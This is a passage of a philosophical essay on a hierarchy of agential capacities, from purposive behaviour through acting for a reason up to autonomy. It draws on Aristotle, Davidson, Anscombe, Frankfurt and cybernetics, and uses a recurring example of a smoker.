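# A hierarchy of agential capacities: from purposive behaviour to autonomous action

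## Five kinds of action, and what it means for one to presuppose another

In philosophy an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Fires and rivers bring about changes too, so philosophers of action usually have something narrower in mind than causing things to happen. Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* starts from the difference between what merely happens and what is done for a purpose, as when a hummingbird drinks nectar, a dog chases a ball or a person builds a house. The person can usually explain why she is building, can change her mind after thinking it over, and can wonder whether she cares too much about houses. Nobody supposes that the hummingbird does all this. Many philosophers therefore sort action into kinds and order them from the simple pursuit of a goal up to self-government. Anyone who accepts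 this order must explain why the higher kinds need the lower ones, and takes on commitments about which animals and machines could be capable of them.

A smoker can illustrate each kind of action. While reading at her desk, she reaches for the packet without noticing, and her hand goes round the coffee cup in its way. This is purposive behaviour, which aims at a goal and adjusts when something interferes, whether or not the agent has a reason in mind. Later, with a difficult phone call ahead, she lights a cigarette to calm her nerves. She is now acting for a reason, which means doing something in the light of a consideration that, from her point of view, counts in favour of it. The next day she weighs smoking before the call against waiting until it is over. This is deliberation, active thinking that aims to settle what to do by weighing considerations for and against the options.

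One evening the craving returns, and she asks whether she wants it to move her at all. This is reflection, in which an agent thinks about her own motives or reasons and assesses them. Some weeks later, a colleague offers her a cigarette and she refuses, because she has a policy of not smoking and stands by it. Her refusal is autonomous action, in which attitudes that count as the agent's own govern what she does. Autonomy in this sense is different from working without supervision.

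People understandably read these as steps. It seems she could hardly weigh smoking against waiting if nothing ever counted for her as a reason to do either. It is harder to settle whether each step depends on the one below it.

### The standard theory of action

Modern discussion mostly starts in the middle of the list, with acting for a reason. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, and it does identify intentional action by a question that one person can put to another. The question doesn't apply if the agent was unaware of doing the thing, and she may be aware of it under only one description. In the extracts printed in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows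 that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, although he is doing only one thing. Similarly, if the smoker's cigarette sets off an alarm she knew nothing about, she lit the cigarette intentionally and set off the alarm unintentionally, in a single act.

The causal part of the theory comes from a 1963 essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude", anything from a sense of duty to a passing whim, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason and claimed that it causes the action. His argument concerns what it means to act because of a reason. Suppose the smoker wants to calm her nerves and to get out of a dull meeting, and believes that a cigarette will do both. Either reason would make sense of her going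 outside. If she went out to calm her nerves, something must distinguish that reason from the one she had but did not act on. Davidson's answer is that the first reason caused her action.

On the standard theory, an action is behaviour that stands in the right causal relation to mental states that rationalise it, meaning states that make it intelligible from the agent's point of view. The relation has to be the right one because mental states can also cause behaviour by accident. If wanting to light the cigarette made the smoker's hands shake so badly that the lighter sparked, her desire would have caused the lighting, but she would not have lit it intentionally. Davidson himself devised cases of this type, and there is no agreed way to exclude them. Later versions of the theory add intentions to beliefs and desires, because a person can want clean teeth and know that only a dentist will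 help, yet not go until she intends to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson came to accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

The causal claim does not come from Anscombe, who denied that motives are causes. Her account of practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves, underlies the main rival to causal theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* therefore separates a standard *conception*, which she and Davidson share, from the standard *theory*, which is his. On the shared conception, action in general is explained in terms of intentional action, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason.

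Philosophers disagree about how much of the list the theory covers. On the modest reading, given in the same entry, the theory explains intentional agency and leaves room both for more basic kinds that need no mental representation of a goal and for more refined kinds such as autonomous action. According to Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, a theorist who takes intentional action as the model finds it difficult to give a positive account of the elementary forms. Much writing on the subject also aims to explain what Ferrero calls full-blooded agency, the combination of planning, self-knowledge, reflection and answerability typical of adult human action. It would be a mistake to treat this combination as one more step above autonomy.

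### Presupposition

In ordinary speech, to say that one thing presupposes another can mean little more than that it comes later. A hierarchy of capacities needs a tighter relation. Take two capacities, H and L. H presupposes L if:

- necessarily, whatever has H has L; and
- L helps to explain H.

The order between them is strict if, in addition, something can have L without having H.

Because of the word "necessarily", the first condition covers possible beings as well as actual ones. One coherent case of a being that has H but lacks L would refute it, even if no such being has ever lived. A survey of known creatures can support the condition but cannot prove it, because two capacities might always occur together through some accident of evolution. The condition is also transitive. If autonomy requires reflection and reflection requires deliberation, then autonomy requires deliberation, even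 if no one has argued for that link directly.

The second condition is needed because L could necessarily accompany H without H presupposing it. Metaphysicians met a similar problem when they tried to analyse dependence in general. On an older analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* sets out, one thing depends on another if it could not exist unless the other did. Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates cannot exist without each other, so on this analysis each depends on the other. Yet it is plausible that the set depends on Socrates, while belonging to a set is no part of what it is to be Socrates. The analysis also implies that any two numbers depend on each other, if all numbers exist necessarily. Similarly, for capacities, it is necessary that whatever can deliberate is such that seven is a prime number, but nobody would list that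 fact among the foundations of deliberation. The second condition therefore requires L to contribute to an account of what H is or how it is possible.

A second distinction from that entry is between depending on a particular thing and depending generically, on there being things of a certain kind. A living organism depends generically on cells, since it cannot exist without cells but can survive the replacement of any particular one. Presupposition between capacities is also generic. If deliberation presupposes acting for reasons, then a deliberator must be able to act for some reasons or other, but there need be no particular reason she must always be able to act for.

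Neither condition is about time. Children typically pursue goals before they can defend their choices, and simple organisms came before complicated ones, but these sequences don't establish whether one capacity presupposes another. A capacity might need another in order to develop but then continue without it, as a child needs parents to come into existence but can outlive them. One capacity would then come before the other, but the first condition would fail. Two capacities could also emerge together even though one presupposes the other.

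Aristotle had already distinguished these ideas in *Categories*, where he listed four senses in which one thing can be "prior" to another and then added a fifth. First, a thing can be older. Second, its existence can be implied by another thing's but not the reverse, as the existence of two implies that of one. Third, it can come earlier in an exposition, as letters come before syllables. Fourth, it can be better or more honourable, a usage he thought perhaps the most far-fetched. Fifth, when two things imply each other, one may still be the cause of the other. For example, a man exists if and only if the statement that he exists is true, but his existence explains the statement's truth, not the other way round. The definition of a strict order given above combines the one-way implication of the second sense with the explanatory priority of the fifth. The *Metaphysics*, in the IntraText version,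 credits Plato with using the one-way relation, in which some things can exist without others, but those others cannot exist without them.

Aristotle's doubt about the honorific sense matters here because "higher" can suggest "better". Ferrero also treats whether the more complex forms of agency are better as a separate question. The smoker may deliberate carefully and talk herself into the cigarette. A passer-by who snatches a toddler back from the kerb without deliberating acts no less well for it.

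### Aristotle's series

The oldest model of an ordering like this comes from Aristotle's *On the Soul*, where "soul" means whatever makes a living thing alive. Plants have only the power to feed themselves, with which he grouped reproduction. Animals also have sensation, at least touch. Some animals can also move from place to place, and human beings can think. Each term in the series, he wrote, "potentially contains its predecessor", as a quadrilateral contains a triangle (J. A. Smith's translation has "square"). A diagonal divides any ordinary four-sided figure into two triangles, but until someone draws it, the triangle is in the figure only potentially. Every quadrilateral has this potential, while a triangle can exist without a quadrilateral.

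Aristotle's series meets some of the conditions for presupposition better than others. It meets strictness, since plants feed without perceiving and many animals have touch without sight or hearing. For necessity, he mostly offers the observation that perception is never *found* apart from self-nutrition. He also limits his claim about calculation to mortal beings and sets aside the mind that knows by immediate intuition as a different problem, so the claim does not cover everything that thinks and falls short of the first condition. On explanation, he defers the question of why the powers form a series at all.

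He does explain one link, between sensation and desire. Whatever has touch can feel pleasure and pain, whatever can feel these has pleasant and painful things present to it, and desire is appetite for the pleasant. So anything that can sense can also desire. This argument has the right form, because it infers the presence of one power from what another involves. It also implies that sensation never occurs without appetite, so appetite is not strictly a step above sensation.

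Aristotle argued from the comparison with figures that a definition fitting every figure expresses the peculiar nature of none, and that the same is true of soul. The inquirer should therefore ask what the soul of a plant is, and then that of an animal and a human being. Ferrero similarly declines to open with a definition of agency, because any quick one would be either uninformative or too broad. The five kinds of action are likewise easier to define one at a time. The comparison with figures is limited, though, because a triangle is the same sort of figure whether or not a quadrilateral surrounds it, while philosophers still dispute whether the lower capacities stay the same in a creature that gains reason.

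### Capacity and exercise

Presupposition holds between capacities, and an agent can have a capacity without exercising it. As Ferrero points out, a person under anaesthetic is still an agent, although she is doing nothing. When a spasm moves her arm, she is an agent by nature but not the agent of that movement. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three reasons for calling someone a knower: she belongs to a species that can learn, she has learned grammar and can use it at will, or she is now recognising a letter A. Only the third is the exercise of a capacity. The first two are very different kinds of potentiality, just as a boy can become a general in a different sense from a grown man. "Capacity" here means the second kind, so an infant who will one day deliberate does not yet have the capacity to deliberate.

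The claim that autonomy presupposes deliberation can therefore mean several things. On the strongest reading, every exercise of autonomy involves an exercise of deliberation, so the smoker must deliberate every time she autonomously refuses a cigarette. This is implausible, since a policy is useful partly because she need not reconsider whenever someone offers her one. A weaker reading requires only that she deliberated at some point, perhaps when she adopted the policy. The weakest requires only that she be able to deliberate, so that she could reconsider the policy if, say, a doctor gave her new information.

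The claim about exercises is stronger than the claim about capacities. If every exercise of H involved an exercise of L, then nothing that lacked L could ever exercise H, and it would make little sense to say that it had H. But having H could require having L even if some exercises of H did not involve L. Examples of people who act well without stopping to think therefore count against the claim about exercises but not the claim about capacities. To challenge the claim about capacities, a critic needs an example of an agent who acts autonomously and *could not* deliberate.

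### Rules for attribution

Suppose that H presupposes L and that the order is strict. Then showing that a creature lacks L rules out H, but showing that it has L does not establish H. Evidence for H is also evidence for L. A creature can have the capacity L and still fail to exercise it, even on many occasions, so such failures alone do not rule out H.

There is also a rule for degrees of belief: confidence that something has H may not exceed confidence that it has L. Write P(H) for the probability that a creature has H, and P(H given L) for the probability that it has H on the assumption that it has L. Since nothing has H without L,

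P(H) = P(L) × P(H given L),

and because the second factor is at most 1, P(H) is at most P(L). In a chain of five capacities the factors multiply. The figures below are purely illustrative. They start from a creature that very probably shows purposive behaviour, and each later capacity is less likely than not, or at best an even bet, given the one before it.

| Capacity | Probability, given the one before | Resulting probability |
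|---|---|---|
| Purposive behaviour | 0.9 (no earlier capacity) | 0.9 |
| Acting for a reason | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Deliberation | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Reflection | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Autonomous action | 0.2 | about 0.011 |

Someone who is 90% sure that this creature pursues goals should therefore give it about a one in ninety chance of being autonomous. To get from the same 90% to an even chance of autonomy, they would need conditional probabilities that average about 0.86 over the four steps, and it would be fair to ask what evidence supports each of them.

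The calculation assumes a strict chain, in which each capacity requires the one before it but does not follow automatically from it. If a link fails, the results change. Suppose that reflection required only the ability to act for a reason, with deliberation on a separate branch, and that the probability of reflection given that ability were 0.3. The probability of reflection would then be 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135, two and a half times the figure in the table. Doubt about a link has a similar but smaller effect. A person who thinks that something might have H without L must add the probability of that case to the product, and may then be more confident in H than in L.

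## Purposive behaviour: pursuing a goal without having a reason in view

When a smoker reaches for a packet without noticing, her hand moves around the coffee cup in its way. If the cup were somewhere else, her hand would take a different path and still reach the packet. A ball released inside a bowl also ends up at the bottom, whichever side it starts from, but nobody thinks the ball is pursuing a goal. Purposive behaviour can be the lowest level of the hierarchy only if we can explain this difference between the hand and the ball without mentioning reasons, which belong to higher levels.

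Much of the philosophy of action starts with behaviour that involves beliefs and intentions. In a recent book, Pacherie argues for starting with simpler behaviour and asks what minimal conditions it must meet to count as genuine agency. A philosopher who defines action through beliefs and intentions can describe a walking spider only by what it lacks or by crediting it with faint versions of human attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that we tend to explain even the movements of animated objects by desires and beliefs. It also cites Kim Sterelny's argument that drives can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires can. A desire is usually considered a state that represents something, whereas a drive can be a more basic mechanism.

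### Staying on course

*Agency as Internal Control*, by Babcock and McShea, takes two marks of goal-directedness from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points. The paper's main example is a dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps to its line over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

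Many things have these marks. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. A bacterium climbs a sugar gradient from any side, a pupil widens whenever the light fades, and a spider whose path is blocked by a twig climbs over it and continues. Unfortunately, the ball in the bowl also has these marks, since it rolls back after a nudge and reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side. Babcock and McShea accept this kind of result and count a rock falling down a well as goal-directed to a minimal degree.

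The ball's motion alone won't settle the matter. If *x* is its distance from the lowest point of a shallow bowl and *v* its velocity, its acceleration is roughly

−*ax* − *bv*,

where *a* depends on gravity and the curve of the bowl, and *b* on friction. An engineer could build a motorised cart that measures its distance from a mark on a flat floor and accelerates by the same formula. The cart and the ball would move in exactly the same way. But if the engineer covered the cart's sensor, the motor could go on running while the corrections stopped. The ball has no such part. Gravity and the slope make it roll at all, and they also bring it back.

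Experiments on dung beetles show the same separation between moving and correcting. The beetles steer by polarised light in the sky, and when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked this light, they could no longer find their way from the pile. A bacterium in a food gradient alternates straight runs with random tumbles, and runs for longer where food is more concentrated. Without a gradient it still runs and tumbles, but makes no progress in any particular direction. In both organisms, something that registers the surroundings directs a movement that could continue without it. This kind of control seems a better mark of pursuing a goal than persistence and plasticity alone, and engineers were the first to work it out in detail.

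### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a classification of behaviour, which it defined as any externally detectable change in a thing. It called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event.

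Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. They relied mainly on a narrower notion, behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the thing's present state and the goal governs what it does next. A clock runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purpose, but it doesn't work towards a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, and they called such machines intrinsically purposeful.

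One of their examples is a machine that steers towards a moving light. A simplified version of it goes through four steps:

1. Sensors register the direction of the light.
2. The machine compares this direction with its own heading. The difference is the error, say 40 degrees.
3. A motor turns the machine by some fraction *k* of the error, in the direction that reduces it.
4. The new heading changes what the sensors register, and the cycle starts again.

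If the light stays still, each error is (1 − *k*) times the one before, so whether the errors shrink depends on the size of the correction. A gust that knocks the machine 15 degrees off course needs no special treatment, because it only changes the next error.

| Correction (*k*) | Successive errors, in degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 | The machine settles on the light |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 | It overshoots, then settles |
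| 2.5 | 40, −60, 90, −135 | It swings more and more widely |
| −0.5 | 40, 60, 90, 135 | It turns away: positive feedback |

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the widening swings with a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. A patient with this damage shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further as the glass approaches, until the water spills. From this they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison also supports their philosophical account, because the patient is plainly trying to drink and fails just as a faulty feedback loop would.

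The account also answers an old worry that explaining behaviour by a goal means a future event causes a present one. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the behaviour, so a torpedo can have a goal even in a fully deterministic world.

Some purposive behaviour does not fit the feedback account well. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if a signal before the strike is enough, in which case the error does not control the movement as it happens. Goals that do not exist raise a further difficulty. A cat can wait at a hole after the mouse has gone, and an absent mouse cannot provide a signal. Yin,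 in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, holds that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. This avoids the difficulty, because the cat is then working towards a certain kind of input. But it also implies that a thermostat with a candle under its sensor has fully achieved its goal even if the room is freezing.

A more serious problem is that the account counts too many things as having goals. Many people will accept that a thermostat has one, at least if "goal" doesn't imply wanting. But the account also includes the pupil of the eye. In bright light the pupil narrows, less light enters, and the narrowing stops. This is a genuine feedback loop, yet a person whose pupils narrow is not pursuing anything by it. Her body contains many other loops, such as those that regulate temperature and blood sugar, and nobody would list these among the things she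 does. Even if feedback shows that a movement has a goal, the goal may not be the agent's.

### Guidance by the agent

Harry Frankfurt took up this gap in *The Problem of Action* (1978), where he set out to explain the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. The standard theory explains the contrast by prior causes, such as beliefs and desires. Frankfurt objected that this treats an action and a mere happening as though they could be alike in themselves and differ only in their histories. He thought the difference lay in whether the agent guides the movement while it is going on.

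Guidance does not require constant interference. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill and is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The example is also a reason not to identify the agent with the source of energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the air supplies the energy, but a bird that steers from one updraught to the next is surely doing something.

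Frankfurt called a movement purposive when it is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, provided that whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. He then distinguished purposive movement guided by the agent from purposive movement guided only by some mechanism inside her. The dilation of a person's pupils when the light fades is of the second kind, because she does not dilate them herself. His best-known example contrasts a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs make similar motions because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, discusses another version, in which someone makes the legs move with an electric shock. The spider's own muscles then do the work, but it is still passive. It is active when it spins a web, and Frankfurt thought this was so even though it has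 no capacity for practical reasoning.

The spider example counts against the standard theory only if the spider has no intentions, and the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* ask whether we can be sure of that. Evidence about the jumping spider *Portia*, which hunts other spiders, gives some grounds for doubt. In the Australian rainforest, Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one fail to lure its prey to the edge of a web, disappear for about an hour, and return on a rock above the web, from which it lowered itself on a thread and attacked. This looks a good deal like planning. A defender of Frankfurt could use a simpler animal, but it would then be less obvious that the animal guides anything. The smoker's unnoticed reach may be a safer example because it does not depend on what spiders think, but a causal theorist can still reply that the smoker had a desire she failed to notice.

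The spider example helps show where purposive behaviour belongs in the hierarchy, whether or not it succeeds as an objection to the standard theory. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action placed the spider's purposeful activity on a separate level between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. But Frankfurt left largely unexplained what makes guidance the agent's own. Buehler looks to empirical psychology for an answer in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, and others have looked to biology.

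### Behaviour of the whole organism

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, proposed that the most basic agency is functional, coordinated behaviour of the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities, not merely from a subsystem. Such behaviour requires no beliefs or intentions, and Burge thought it did not require perception either. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by coordinating the beating of the tiny hairs that cover it, and Burge counted this as primitive agency. The response of the pupil of the eye does not qualify, because it belongs to a subsystem. Burge held that primitive agency is subject to standards of success even though the organism cannot appreciate them. These standards, which he called natural norms, concern how well the organism's functioning serves its ends.

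It is hard to say when a movement belongs to the whole mover, and McAdam works through several attempts. Defining self-movement as movement with an internal cause is too broad, because his terrier Scooter would then count as wagging his tail even if a swallowed electrode were sending signals to his motor cortex. Requiring the cause to be a proper part of the mover rules out the electrode but is still not enough. Suppose a robot's temperature control breaks down, disconnects the motor control and starts driving the wheels, and for a while its random output happens to match what the robot would have done anyway. The cause is a proper part of the robot, but the robot isn't really moving itself, because nothing connects the movements to what it senses and the match will not last.

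McAdam therefore looks for the *right* part, one whose function is to produce movements that contribute to the functioning of the whole. This condition is still too broad, because an animal's gut muscles and a robot's cooling fan both meet it, while McAdam has in mind grasping objects and finding a way through the surroundings. The case of digestion suggests that a movement must not only serve the whole but also be part of the creature's dealings with its environment, directed by what the creature registers there.

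Burge's word "central" is hard to apply to the smallest organisms. A spider has a nervous system that brings information together and coordinates its legs, but a bacterium has no nervous system. One could reply that its sensing and swimming are integrated enough for the cell to move as a unit, although "central" then means little more than "integrated". Fulda argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that cognitive agents have. On his view, agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers, and this capacity does not require cognition. If he is right, we can, without attributing a mind to a bacterium, say that it really does pursue sugar.

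### Individuality, activity and norms

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for a minimal agent. It must be an individual, marked off from its surroundings by its own organisation and not by an observer's choice. It must be the source of activity, modulating its exchange with the environment rather than merely undergoing it. And it must itself give rise to the norms by which this activity can succeed or fail.

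A living cell meets all three through its metabolism, the chemical activity that continually rebuilds it. Metabolic reactions produce the cell's membrane, which holds those reactions together. The cell also swims, which changes what it encounters. It will fall apart if it stops taking in food, so climbing the sugar gradient is good for it and drifting away is bad, regardless of what anyone thinks.

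Present machines do not qualify on this view, even if they move about a great deal. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which looks like feeding. But the robot does not produce or repair its own body, so its activity does not explain why the robot exists. Its designers set both its boundary and the standard for how well it cleans. The condition excludes these machines because of how they are organised, and would admit an artificial system that produced and maintained itself.

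Metabolism explains why an organism has something at stake, but it is less clear that every pursuit of a goal must serve self-maintenance. The smoker's unnoticed reach for the packet works against her survival in the long run, yet the movement is as well directed towards a goal as any other. Defenders can reasonably reply that organisms have other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits, which bring their own norms. Smoking strengthens the habit of smoking, and the reach succeeds or fails by the standard of that habit. But this reply weakens the link between goals and metabolism, and a machine might have self-sustaining habits too.

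Another objection is that the designers' role proves little. The bacterium's responses also have an outside origin, in natural selection, so such an origin cannot by itself prevent a goal from belonging to a system. McAdam, who also thinks that self-movement involves norms, allows a robot's norms to come from what it was built to do, and counts the Mars Rover as a self-mover. The dispute may depend on whether a goal has to matter to the system that pursues it. If it does, self-maintenance is a plausible basis for the requirement. Otherwise, the self-maintenance condition concerns welfare, and the feedback loop and the organisation of the whole are enough for purpose.

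Babcock and McShea extend agency even to hurricanes. A hurricane draws energy from warm air, and its rotation forms and directs the eye and the eye wall within it. On their view, a system has agency to the degree that its larger structures direct the parts inside them. They therefore say that a bacterium has *more* agency outside a food gradient than in one, since nothing external then directs it, although it will eventually starve. They welcome this result because they do not think more agency is always better. But the degree of internal direction is the wrong measure of purposive behaviour. A bacterium outside any gradient still has the capacity to pursue food, even though it cannot exercise it to any effect there. A hurricane has no comparable capacity, since nothing in it would turn it back from cold water.

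### Stricter thresholds

Some philosophers would deny that anything described so far is enough for agency. In an essay on animals and free will in The Philosophers' Magazine, Helen Steward argues that only things with two-way powers are agents. A two-way power is a power to do something or to refrain in the same circumstances. Iron has no such power when it rusts. We say that oxygen and water act on iron, but we could equally say that the iron acts on them, since the reaction simply occurs when they meet. Copper sulphate likewise has the power to dissolve in water but no power to refrain, which Steward, following the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, calls a one-way power.

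She thinks many animals have them. Instinct supplies a dog's general goals, but the dog can settle whether to urinate now or run after the stick. A spider is much more constrained, but it may still settle where to build its web, and she cites *Portia*'s long detour as evidence that even a spider can choose its means. The bacterium presumably can't settle anything. Its random tumbling doesn't change this, because chance leaves two outcomes open without making it up to the bacterium which one occurs.

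Steward believes that the two-way powers she requires of agents are hard to reconcile with determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix everything that happens. If determinism were true, nothing would be an agent on her account, and a spider spinning its web would be in the same position as rusting iron. Yet a spider that walks would still differ from one whose legs are moved by strings. An account of purposive behaviour has to capture this difference, so the power to refrain looks more like a further capacity that some goal-pursuing creatures have.

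Frankfurt also argued that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise, which seems to put him at odds with Steward. But Di Nucci contends in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that this argument works only if we do not understand action as guidance. The coasting driver guides the car because he could intervene, and an agent who could not have done otherwise may have lost that ability. If so, guidance includes some power to do otherwise, although being able to correct a movement that goes wrong is a weaker power than being able to refrain from it in exactly the same circumstances.

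In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) draws on computational neuroscience to set a different threshold. He holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it took one action or another. He intends this definition to cover artificial as well as natural agents.

Modelling outcomes in this way requires more than prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. But the cat could do this by predicting only the mouse's path, without comparing the outcomes of running different ways. *Portia* is a better candidate for modelling outcomes, because its detour took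 it out of sight of its prey and seems to have depended on where the route would lead.

This requirement does not simply add to that of Barandiaran and colleagues. A chess program that compares the results of possible moves has a model of outcomes but no metabolism, while a bacterium maintains itself but probably does not compare possible outcomes. The proposals therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of strictness. But a creature that selects an action by its modelled outcome must already be able to direct its behaviour at that outcome, which is some reason to treat modelling, too, as a refinement of goal pursuit.

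### Does thinking presuppose self-movement?

The ordering of the capacities also depends on whether the higher ones require the capacity for purposive behaviour. McAdam argues that they do, at least in action. He compares someone who eats a plate of veal after reflecting on the moral issues, someone who feels warm and opens a window without thinking about it, and someone having a seizure. Only the diner deliberates, but the diner and the person at the window are both active, while the person having the seizure is passive.

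McAdam says that the difference between activity and passivity is basic self-movement, the power to initiate and control one's bodily behaviour. Deliberation cannot make the difference, since the person at the window was active without deliberating. If the diner's arm had moved without any exercise of this power, her careful reflection would not have made its movement something she did. Exercising higher rational capacities in action therefore presupposes the capacity for self-movement. McAdam directs the argument against philosophers who try to restore the agent's role in the causal theory by adding more sophisticated mental states. He thinks that if it is unclear how movements caused by simple desires can be the agent's own, appealing to more sophisticated desires will not explain it.

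McAdam argues that deliberate bodily action is impossible without self-movement, and he explains why: self-movement makes the bodily part of the action something the agent does. His argument therefore satisfies both parts of the definition of presupposition. The order is also strict, because cats move themselves but do not reflect on the ethics of what they eat. The diner and the cat may not share the same capacity, however. McAdam himself says that a human who peels and eats a banana differs from a monkey that does so, because norms shape the place of eating in a human life. His argument establishes that deliberate bodily action requires some power of self-movement, but not whether reason changes that power.

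The words "in action" limit the conclusion further. Suppose a mathematician has never been able to move, not even her eyes, but thinks clearly and spends her days on proofs. She considers whether to attack a theorem directly or prove an easier case first, and decides on the easier case. She is deliberating about what to do, although everything she can do takes place in thought. This description seems coherent, so the capacity to deliberate does not presuppose the capacity to move one's body, even if all real thinkers develop from creatures that move.

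Her case is consistent with the wider claim that deliberation presupposes the pursuit of goals. When her attention wanders, she brings it back to the theorem. When a line of proof fails, she tries another, and she would have reached the easier case from a different starting point too. Her thinking has a goal, and she adjusts her thinking when something interferes. If thoughts about the theorem merely drifted through her mind, she would no longer seem to be deliberating, even if they happened to arrive in the order of a proof, because she would not be trying to settle anything.

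Purposive behaviour can therefore remain the lowest level of the hierarchy if "behaviour" includes what an agent does in thought. Accounts that tie purpose to bodily movement or to interaction with an environment describe how animals pursue goals, and perhaps the only way any actual creature began to pursue them. But they are too narrow to describe what every possible deliberator must have.

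## Acting for a reason

At four o'clock the smoker goes outside for a cigarette. She has a difficult phone call to make at half past, and she thinks smoking will steady her for it. She doesn't know that the other person has cancelled the call, or that a faulty boiler is filling her office with carbon monoxide. Her nicotine level has also been falling since lunch, which has made her restless.

Someone who asks for "the reason" she went out could mean one of three things. The carbon monoxide is a reason *for* her to go out. It justifies leaving but doesn't explain why she left. The falling nicotine is part of the reason *why* she went, but it doesn't justify going, and she never thought about it. The reason *for which* she went is that she had a call to make. She acted on that consideration, but it did not in fact justify going, because the call had been cancelled.

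In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) distinguishes the reason why someone does something from a reason for him to do it. Parkinson's disease, for example, can be the reason why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. Velleman uses both notions to define the reason for which someone acts as a consideration that explains the action because the agent responded to it as if it justified the action, whether or not it did. There may be a reason for a bacterium to swim towards sugar, and there is certainly a reason why it does, but acting for a reason requires more than these.

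### What a belief and a desire add

On the standard theory, acting for a reason also requires a desire and a belief that together rationalise the behaviour and cause it. An imaginary bee in Lilian O'Brien's *Intentional agency* (2019) illustrates why having two states might be better than having one. Registering nearby nectar directly triggers the bee's flight, so it keeps trying to reach the nectar however much evidence there is of a barrier in between. If the bee had a separate desire for nectar, information that the nectar was out of reach could suppress that desire and end the useless effort.

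Separate states can also combine in new ways. If the smoker wants to be calm, she goes outside when she believes that a cigarette will calm her, and to the kitchen when she believes that tea will work better. The light-seeking machine described earlier has an error signal that turns it towards the light, but it has no state that could combine with different information to make another movement sensible.

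Anscombe and the early Davidson both modelled rationalisation on Aristotle's practical syllogism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One premise corresponds to the agent's goal (being calm for the call) and the other to her view of how to reach it (a cigarette would calm her). She need not recite the premises to herself. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, counts this as an advantage of the theory, because people do many things for reasons without consciously reasoning first. A disposition to reason from the end to the means is arguably enough.

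### Causing in the right way

Davidson's best-known example is similar to the case of the smoker whose shaking hands sparked the lighter. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The wish so unnerves him that his hands go slack, and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief rationalise letting go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he did not drop his partner for a reason, or act at all.

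In a case devised by Roderick Chisholm, the causal chain goes wrong later. A man who means to kill his uncle for the inheritance is driving to the uncle's house when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew acts, since he is driving the car, but the death matches his intention only by coincidence.

A natural way to handle the climber's case is to require that the intention guide the movement. If he had let go on purpose, his intention would have gone on controlling his hand. He would have shaken the rope loose if it had caught on his glove, and he could have tightened his grip again if his partner had found a ledge. He has no such control when nerves loosen his grip. Schlosser mentions two ways guidance might work in simple bodily actions. The intention may keep the movement going, or a causal feedback loop may correct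 it. For complex actions like the nephew's, what happens must also match the agent's plan, and the nephew's plan did not include a collision on the way.

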